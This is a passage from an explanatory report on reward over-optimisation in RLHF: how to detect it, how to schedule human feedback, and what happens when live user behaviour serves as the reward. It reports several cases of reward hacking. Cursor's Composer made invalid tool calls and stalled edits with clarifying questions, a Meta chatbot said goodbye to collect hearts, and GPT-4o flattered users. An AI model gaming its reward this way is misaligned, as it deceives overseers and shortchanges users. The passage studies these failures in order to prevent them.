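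I think the human measurements still show that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but they are weak evidence that a well-built training run produces such a model. The programming result looks stronger, though the training code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled raters far less often. Before a run starts, someone should therefore spend an hour or two checking a sample of the data to make sure that the reward model and the raters both see enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

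### Checks during training

A cap or penalty on KL divergence from the starting model takes no human time once someone has set its size, but the right size is hard to choose because it depends on where the true reward peaks. It may also differ between training methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers does for the same improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and never raised the best true reward reached at a given KL divergence.

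A policy can also exploit a large error in the reward model while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays small. Suppose the starting policy gives a nonsensical answer once in a billion times and the reward model scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times gains 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail in this way if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are common enough. The reward models they measured appeared not to have such errors, but they warn that future ones might.

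A team can train one reward model on each half of its comparisons, train the policy against the first, and score it with the second, held-out model. Bai and colleagues did this in a 2022 experiment, described by Eisenstein and colleagues, and saw the two scores diverge as the policy moved away from its starting point. This method needs no extra labels, but the reward model used for training learns from only half the comparisons. For Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, that would have lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

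The two halves come from the same raters, so both models can pick up the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less over-optimisation when they graded their policies with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons than when they used a language model not trained on them.

**Ensemble disagreement.** Several reward models can score each answer, and a wide spread in their scores is a sign that the answer is unlike their training data. Coste and colleagues used either the lowest of five models' scores as the reward, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, both methods prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as large to prevent it, and that reduced performance.

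However, their labels came from a gold model. With human labels, Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the comparison data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original.

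Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses this. Suppose each of J models scores an answer as its true quality plus a shared error c plus an error u of its own. Then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\quad \text{disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

The shared error doesn't appear in the disagreement. If five models have no shared error and their individual error variance, Var(u), is 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of their average is 0.2. If the shared error variance, Var(c), is 1 and Var(u) is 0.1, disagreement drops to 0.08 while the error variance of the average rises to 1.02. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, because the same scores would result if the answers really were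 that good. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality. If the models share a bias toward lists or long answers, a person who reads 20 answers from each version of the policy would probably notice within minutes.

**Early stopping.** The team saves copies of the policy during training and goes back to an earlier one when true quality starts to fall. The timing needn't be exact. In the worked example, stopping anywhere between a KL divergence of 12 and 32 gives at least 96% of the best possible reward. But the team needs a signal other than the reward model's score to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) uses the policy's results on separate tests. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to stop real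 runs, and GPT-4 judged the resulting models better than those trained with a KL penalty. Neither method takes up raters' time, but each can miss a loss of quality that its signal doesn't measure.

The most direct check is to have people compare the current policy's answers with an earlier version's, and to keep those labels out of training. Suppose the reward model scores each new answer 2 points above the old one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer the new answers 88% of the time. If they prefer them only 55% of the time, most of the increase in score doesn't reflect human preferences.

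With 400 comparisons, the measured preference is accurate to within about five percentage points. At two minutes each, they take about 13 hours to rate and cost about $520, using Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison. Narrowing the margin to two points would take 2,400 comparisons, or 80 hours. Even ten checks of 400 would take only about 130 hours, compared with the thousands spent labelling Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding prompts designed to provoke failures, since ordinary ones may not trigger the flaw.

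These comparisons don't help if the answers fool the raters, and developers who read a few samples can be fooled in the same way. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models.

The remaining option is to have people with more time or knowledge than the usual raters check the answers. For the story questions, three to five people per question produced the answer key, with no time limit. If three experts each spend half an hour per answer, reviewing 50 answers takes 75 hours of their time in total. Fifty answers are too few to measure a small decline, but if the experts find that 15 of the 40 answers the usual raters approved are wrong, more labels from the same raters won't fix the reward.

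## Choosing which questions to ask and how often to ask again

Continued labelling stopped Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents from exploiting loopholes because each new batch of clips showed what the agents were doing at the time. A label's value therefore depends on when a team asks for it. The team can collect all labels before training starts (*offline* feedback), in rounds during training (*periodic* feedback) or continuously as the policy changes (*online* feedback). It can also choose which behaviour to ask about.

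Christiano and colleagues tested offline feedback by giving some agents labels only on clips from the start of training. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so their rallies were extremely long. The labels came from a program that knew the true score, so human error can't explain the failure. A more likely cause is that the early clips showed untrained agents, which missed the ball often and hardly ever scored. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

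The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main difficulties with preference data. The labels need to be on the current model's own answers, and collecting them is expensive and complex. Keeping the labels current requires more rounds of collection, which adds to the expense and complexity.

### Live labelling at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried online feedback on a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers hired through the company Scale AI picked the best of four texts, and a reward model learned from their choices. Training ran for 2 million episodes. Before episode n, the system needed this many labels:

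$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the total. With 10,000 of 60,000 labels collected in advance, the system would need 47,500 by the halfway point, so it asks most of its questions early. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. To make that less likely, the system always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them.

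Collecting labels during training (online) rather than in advance (offline) brought no benefit on simple tasks. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 offline labels worked as well as 5,000 online labels, and 20,000 were hardly better. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, the labellers preferred the online model to the offline one 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.) But the researchers couldn't afford to repeat runs with human labels, and on Reddit posts the labellers preferred a 30,000-label model to the 60,000-label model 60% of the time. The online model's advantage on summaries could therefore be mostly chance.

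The researchers were much clearer about the practical problems. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran in one system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and it was hard to work on one part alone. Quality control was also too slow. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers.

In this OpenAI project, labellers liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. The final model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because looking for copied text is a quick way to check a summary's accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues thought that the pace of live data collection had helped to hide the problem from them.

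In another run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, as Toyota factory workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

They recommended that later work collect labels in batches. Researchers would collect a batch of labels, train a reward model, freeze that model while the policy trains, and then collect labels on the new policy's answers. This gives the labelling company time to check its workers and lets the researchers debug one part at a time.

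### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes roughly weekly rounds of feedback and retraining at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose the better of two answers at each turn. In every round the researchers trained new reward models and policies on all the data collected so far, then gave the new policies to the crowdworkers. They call this "online" training, but it is periodic in the sense used here.

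The researchers wanted people to compare better answers. A reward model trained mostly on mediocre answers learns little about the difference between a good answer and an excellent one, and that difference soon matters when training a policy. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, so the researchers had crowdworkers compare answers from several versions of the policy at once to avoid near-copies.

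Their most careful test used two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. The first held only comparisons of answers from the early models. The second was an equal mix of comparisons of answers from the early models, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the policies trained in rounds. They trained a policy on each dataset with all other settings the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the mix. A third of the mix came from picking the best of several answers, which needs no reinforcement learning, so the result is more direct evidence for asking about better answers than for asking on a weekly schedule.

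Better answers were also harder to rank. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the early data, 70% on the best-of-several answers, and 67% on answers from the policies trained in rounds.

The wording of the question mattered too. To explore how the models could go wrong, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and then choose the *more* harmful of two. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request, and more labels from the same question would not have supplied them. Some early policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this, and the researchers planned to ask for the best answer in future.

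### More labels or more prompts

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that extra data improves RLHF less than it improves a language model's initial training on text. The small gains came from giving the policy more prompts to practise on, so they are not evidence that more human labels bring little benefit. With more than 200,000 prompts and a fixed reward model, the reward kept rising, while results on maths and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off.

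More data for the reward model helped. Hou and colleagues varied both the number of maths questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions per question, up to 40. For the same total amount of data, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question, and the improvement was nearly proportional to the number of questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste. It still suggests that a team collecting 10,000 labels should cover many prompts once before covering a few many times.

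The new prompts also have to be good. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model noticeably worse. The paper attributes this to a shortage of high-quality prompts.

### Efficient exploration

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest saving in labels so far. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt and 64 comparisons per batch. They compared four schedules:

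| Schedule | Answers in each comparison | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | Retrained from scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices |
| Online | Two from the current policy, picked at random from 16 | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The two of 16 whose comparison should teach the reward model most | After every 64 choices |

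Online training had a known weakness: after some number of batches, the policy's performance collapsed. Going back to an earlier version or training more slowly avoids the collapse but gives a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive number, ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce an answer Y when comparing it with another answer, Y′:

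$$\text{signal} = \hat{P}[Y \succ Y'] - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.20 for Y and −0.20 for Y′. With an ε of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. The policy still moves towards the better answer, but on balance it becomes more likely to write text like what it has just written. The paper shows that this prevents the collapse but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability doesn't determine where that probability goes, and some of it may go to nonsense the policy would never otherwise have produced.

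The researchers attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model to pick the questions, which increased the model's size by well under 5%. Each member of the ensemble combines a network that learns from the choices with a random one that never changes. The random networks make the members' predictions differ until data brings them into agreement. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs, and every member predicts which answer in each pair would win. The system then sends out the pair with the most varied predictions for comparison.

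A pair is worth asking about when the members disagree on it, not just when their average prediction is close to 50%. If all 100 members give an answer a 50% chance of being preferred, their predictions have a variance of zero, and the system treats the pair as known to be evenly matched. If half of them say 90% and half say 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is right. In one example, a prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

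With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 choices produced a policy as good as the one from offline training with 200,000. The online and periodic schedules also did much better than offline training, though not as well as this method.

The paper's more famous figure, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting policy after n choices:

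$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

A larger b means that extra labels close the remaining gap to a 100% win rate faster. The new method matches offline training's 200,000-label result with 20,000 labels, and is projected to match its billion-label result with a million. Together, these figures imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If that ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The longest offline run used 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data.

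A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model trained on real human feedback, made all of these choices in place of human raters. It calculated the probability of each choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, then picked one at random according to those probabilities. The simulated raters therefore made mistakes, but of exactly the kind that the learning algorithm assumes. The same reward model graded the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit its flaws would have scored well. The tenfold saving is strong evidence that offline collection wastes labels, but it doesn't establish how many labels the method would save with real people.

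### The delay behind the saving

Simulated raters answer immediately. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, which must run one after another because earlier answers determine the next questions. The run needs about ten hours of answering time if each round takes two minutes, but 313 days if each takes a day.

Offline collection needs ten times as many labels but only one round. At two minutes per comparison, 100 people working eight hours a day would label all 200,000 pairs in just over eight days. A team that collected 90% fewer labels over multiple rounds could therefore finish ten months later than a team that collected them all offline.

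If 64 raters work at the same time and each answers one question per round, a round can take two minutes. They would finish all 20,000 comparisons in a long day, with the same 667 hours of work as at any other pace. But they would have nothing to do while the computers updated the models and wrote new answers. If that took another two minutes per round, the team would pay for twice the hours, unless the raters judged one batch while the computers prepared another.

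Larger batches would also help. Batches of 640 would reduce 313 rounds to 32, but the answers to some questions would make others in the same batch redundant. Asghari and colleagues used only batches of 64, so the number of extra labels needed is unknown.

When answers arrive at different times, a system can also keep learning without waiting for the slowest. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) develops methods for learning from comparisons that arrive after random delays. If the system ignores the missing answers, the quick ones distort what it learns. The methods correct for this by giving more weight to answers that had a smaller chance of arriving in time. They did better than existing methods on simulated problems and at choosing prompts for language models. The paper leaves reinforcement learning with delays to future work.

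### Which pairs are worth asking about

Choosing questions on which reward models disagree has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues tried it in 2017 with three reward models instead of 100, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing questions at random. They called their measure a crude approximation and thought that, ideally, they would estimate how much each answer would improve the agent.

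*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which pair of answers to judge. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, the system chose two, and another language model judged them. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, and also to train a policy with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

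| How the system chose the pair | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Training on the most uncertain pairs worked about as well as training on random ones for the reward model but clearly worse for the policy. DPO trains a policy to write more like the preferred response and less like the rejected one, so each pair needs a good example and a bad one. With pairs chosen for a large gap between the two responses, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 random ones.

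This fits Asghari and colleagues' result better than it first appears to. They had people label the most uncertain pairs, which were in effect the most informative, and trained a reward model on those labels. Most of the comparisons that then trained their policy were clear contrasts between the answers this reward model scored highest and lowest, and they needed no human labels.

In online training, clear contrasts may be harder to find because all the answers come from one policy. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in this setting with models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges. Their system chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the answer pairs with the largest gap by the policy's own estimate. It did no better than random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit was stability.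 On a harmlessness task, the smallest Gemma model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, and almost nothing with selected pairs.

A twentyfold slowdown matters a great deal when an AI judge answers in seconds, but much less when people take a day to reply. Oh et al. tried only one selection method, so their result justifies running a random baseline before building anything complicated, but not giving up on selection.

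A team can choose the rater as well as the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the value of a question depends on who answers it. On evenly matched pairs, a rater who errs 10% of the time provides nearly twice as much information per answer as one who errs 20%. It therefore makes sense to send the more reliable rater the questions on which the ensemble disagrees and leave the easy ones to others.

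### How few questions could be enough

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove that the number of questions need not depend on how complicated the environment is. Their agent first explores without any reward. It then picks a small set of the situations and actions it has met and asks a person whether each action was good or bad. The number of questions grows roughly as

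$$H \cdot \dim_R^2$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode and dim_R measures how complicated the reward function can be. For a reward that depends on a weighted sum of 20 features, dim_R is around 20. With ten steps per episode, the formula gives 4,000, before constants and logarithmic factors that could make the true number much larger. Doubling the number of features would quadruple it. Replacing an empty room with a crowded warehouse would leave it unchanged, as long as the same features determined what counts as good.

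More surprisingly, requiring a policy closer to perfect doesn't increase the number of questions either. Every action is either good or bad, and the person answers correctly with a probability that stays a fixed distance above one half. Once the estimated probability that the person will say "good" is accurate enough, rounding it gives exactly the right reward. After that, improving the policy only requires planning, which takes computation but no human time.

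The proof rests on strong assumptions. The designers must know in advance a family of functions that includes one describing how the person answers. The guarantee weakens if the person is close to guessing on some questions. The agent must also have explored the environment thoroughly, and the amount of exploration needed still grows with the environment's complexity and the accuracy required. A simulated robot arm might come close to meeting these conditions. For a chatbot, nobody knows a simple family of functions that includes one describing what people judge to be a good answer, and no agent can explore all possible conversations first.

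The algorithm picks situations that differ from those already on its list of questions, without using any of the answers. A team could therefore send out the whole list at once and wait for answers only once. Asghari and colleagues need hundreds of rounds because their questions depend on earlier answers and their policy keeps producing new behaviour to ask about.

Theorists are also working on guarantees for comparisons of language-model answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels according to the difficulty of the particular problem.

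### Asking only when progress stalls

A system can also decide when to ask based on training progress. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduce SPARQ, which requests help if performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each request it must wait before making another, and it stops asking when a fixed budget runs out.

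SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube, with a program standing in for the human expert. When SPARQ asked for help, the program chose the next action.

| When the arm got help | Final success rate | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random moments | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |

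SPARQ used half as much help as asking constantly, but so did asking at random. The researchers think this is because the task was simple, as the arm had to learn only where on the table the cube was. They expect SPARQ to have a larger advantage on harder tasks. Even in this task, SPARQ's requests came at a steadier rate, which might be less tiring for a real person.

The rule also needs a reliable measure of progress. For the arm, this was its distance from the cube. In RLHF, checks by people or separate tests would be safer triggers than the obvious substitute, the reward model's score. That score keeps rising while a policy exploits the reward model, so a system that used it would stop asking for feedback when it needed feedback most.

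### Setting a schedule

A team can start by estimating what each extra round is worth. Suppose the tenfold saving held for real raters. Moving from one round of 200,000 labels to 313 rounds totalling 20,000 would save 180,000 labels and add 312 waits. Dividing the saving by 312 gives the most that a wait can cost before the extra rounds lose money:

| Price per label | Saving on labels | Break-even cost per wait | Per hour, if replies take a day |
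|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cents (a quick decision) | $15,000 | $48 | $2 |
| $1.30 (comparing two chatbot answers) | $234,000 | $750 | $31 |
| $135 (three hours of expert work) | $24 million | $78,000 | $3,200 |

It is worth leaving a dollar-an-hour computer, like the one Christiano and colleagues rented, idle for a day to wait for any of these labels. A day's wait is too expensive on a large cluster, unless the cluster has other work to do in the meantime. If each round takes only two minutes and each label costs $1.30, waiting pays off as long as the idle machines cost less than $22,500 an hour. A team should plan more rounds when labels are more expensive and replies are faster.

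Waiting for raters also limits how often a team can collect new feedback. If crowdworkers take two days per batch, 313 rounds would take 626 days. Asghari and colleagues' periodic schedule needs only about eight rounds for 200,000 choices, or about 16 days at that pace, and it already did much better than offline collection. A similar schedule is probably the best compromise for most teams that hire raters in batches.

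When to collect the next round of labels depends on how fast the policy moves away from the answers people have judged. One way to measure this is to compare the scores of the reward model used for training with those of a held-out reward model. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the scores began to diverge after the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. A team that sees the same pattern in a trial run should have new labels ready before the policy reaches that point.

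The reward model may be out of date if it predicts people's choices between the current policy's answers much less accurately than it predicted older choices. But its accuracy can also drop because better answers are harder for people to rank, so the team should have two people judge some of the same pairs. If their agreement has dropped as much as the reward model's accuracy, the questions have become harder, and another round of the same labels may not help much.

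Suppose the reward model stays reliable for five days of training and raters take two days to reply. The team can send out questions on the third day and keep training while it waits, as Ziegler and colleagues did by keeping a queue of questions with their labellers. The answers will be about outputs from a policy that is two days old, which is acceptable if the policy changes slowly. If the reward model stays reliable for only six hours, the same raters are too slow, and the team has to pause training, make smaller updates or find people who respond sooner, such as the users of a live product.

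## Using the behaviour of live users as the reward

People who use a product continually react to it by accepting or ignoring suggestions, undoing edits, complaining, or no longer using it. Reactions that people give in the course of their own work, rather than in answer to questions as a rater would, are called *implicit feedback*. A company can turn them into a reward without having to pay the users for them.

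Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published two accounts of using live users' behaviour as the reward. Its Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. That is about 4,600 a second, more than three times the rate at which AlphaZero played its training games of chess. At 8.3 cents each, the price of a quick crowdworker label, 400 million judgements would cost $33 million a day. Users judge fewer than that because many requests never lead to a suggestion on the screen, but Cursor still has plenty of feedback, and the hard part is working out what it means.

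### Cursor Tab

Sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is a distraction. Tab therefore has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

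$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so Tab should show nothing. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. People still have to choose t. By setting it at 25%, the designers decided that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones.

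The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

An older approach leaves the model unchanged and filters its output. According to Jackson and colleagues, a programmer named Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, computed a score from 11 features of the situation and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

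Its training method needs on-policy data, so each new version has to go out to users before the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate.

By Cursor's own figures, users saw 21% fewer suggestions and accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The figures therefore measure interruptions avoided more than code written.

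### What a keystroke means

Pressing Tab is a fairly clear yes, but *not* pressing it could mean several things. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open tools. The modified editor records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion has therefore rejected it. (The team had too few live users to test this properly, so an AI judge scored the completions instead.)

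*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two general problems with implicit feedback. The feedback lacks definite negative examples, and it has selection bias because the reactions that reach the company aren't a fair sample. Training on more of the same data doesn't solve either problem.

Accepts and rejects also give no information about suggestions that Tab never showed. Other companies avoid this problem by using what the programmer eventually did as the correct answer. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts where in a file the next edit belongs. The first version, trained to imitate recorded editing sessions, jumped too often. The team added examples in which the correct prediction was not to jump, and in a live test users wrote 23% more code with the feature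 than with the standard version. However, they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones.

The team then used reinforcement learning, rewarding predictions close to where the programmer's cursor had actually gone and penalising unnecessary jumps. Rejections fell and the amount of code written with the feature rose again. A recording like this can score any prediction, including ones no user has seen, so the team can score a version without releasing it. This method assumes that the programmer went to the best place.

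*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the code that people end up with. When the model makes a suggestion, the system, at the Chinese company Tencent, saves the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the system extracts the text now between those two parts. A language model trims this to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and further checks remove bad code and private data. The product gets about 2.7 million requests a day, but the main training set had only 50,000 examples.

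Over five months of improvements to this process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users. Echo trains the model to imitate the final code and uses no reinforcement learning, so these results show the value of the data rather than of live rewards. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a quick workaround that the programmer meant to fix later.

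Access to this kind of data depends on users' consent. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on interactions from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. These interactions include the outputs users accept or modify and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Business customers are exempt. GitHub had already trained on interactions from Microsoft employees and reported higher acceptance rates in several programming languages.

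### Composer's five-hour cycle

Users can judge Tab's suggestions in a moment. Cursor's Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project, so no single key press shows whether it did well. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained it on live use anyway.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It updates the model, runs a set of tests to catch regressions and, if the results are good, releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by assigning them to different users (an *A/B test*), it reported these changes:

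| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These figures also come from the company itself, and the post gives neither margins of error nor the number of users. The largest improvement is in speed, which can be measured without human judgement. The other two improvements are small, but such gains could add up if a company can make them several times a day.

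Live training is also a supplement to Composer's main training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor added real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

### Two ways Composer cheated

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, and Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded one earns 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as negative. The post doesn't explain how the problem was discovered.

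The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward encouraged Composer to resume editing, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

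Tab gets a reward of zero for doing nothing, by design, because its inaction barely inconveniences the user. An agent that someone has asked to do a job should be penalised for not doing it.

### Do real users make cheating easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a gap. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it earns the model a higher score. Real users have work to finish, so their dissatisfaction reveals each hack, much as a bug report would. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

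Most of the argument depends on that "if", and Cursor's own examples don't support it much. Engineers caught the unnecessary questions by watching a statistic, which they could also have done in a simulation. During Composer 2's simulated training, the team noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and added extra rewards in response. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem either, since Cursor reports that creating synthetic tasks on a large scale for Composer 2.5 led to unexpected reward hacking.

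Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a better test at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict hearts. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They counted messages without a heart as negatives, although most can't have been bad.

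The signal looked good beforehand. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. Then Han and colleagues trained three versions and gave each at least a million live prompts:

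| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

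Han and colleagues found this hack by reading replies, since the users' feedback had gone up and so did not reveal it. The experiment also shows how noisy rare reactions are. A million prompts would yield 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate and 1,097 with the middle version, but the 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from under 1% to about 19%.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

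OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with a far larger audience. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

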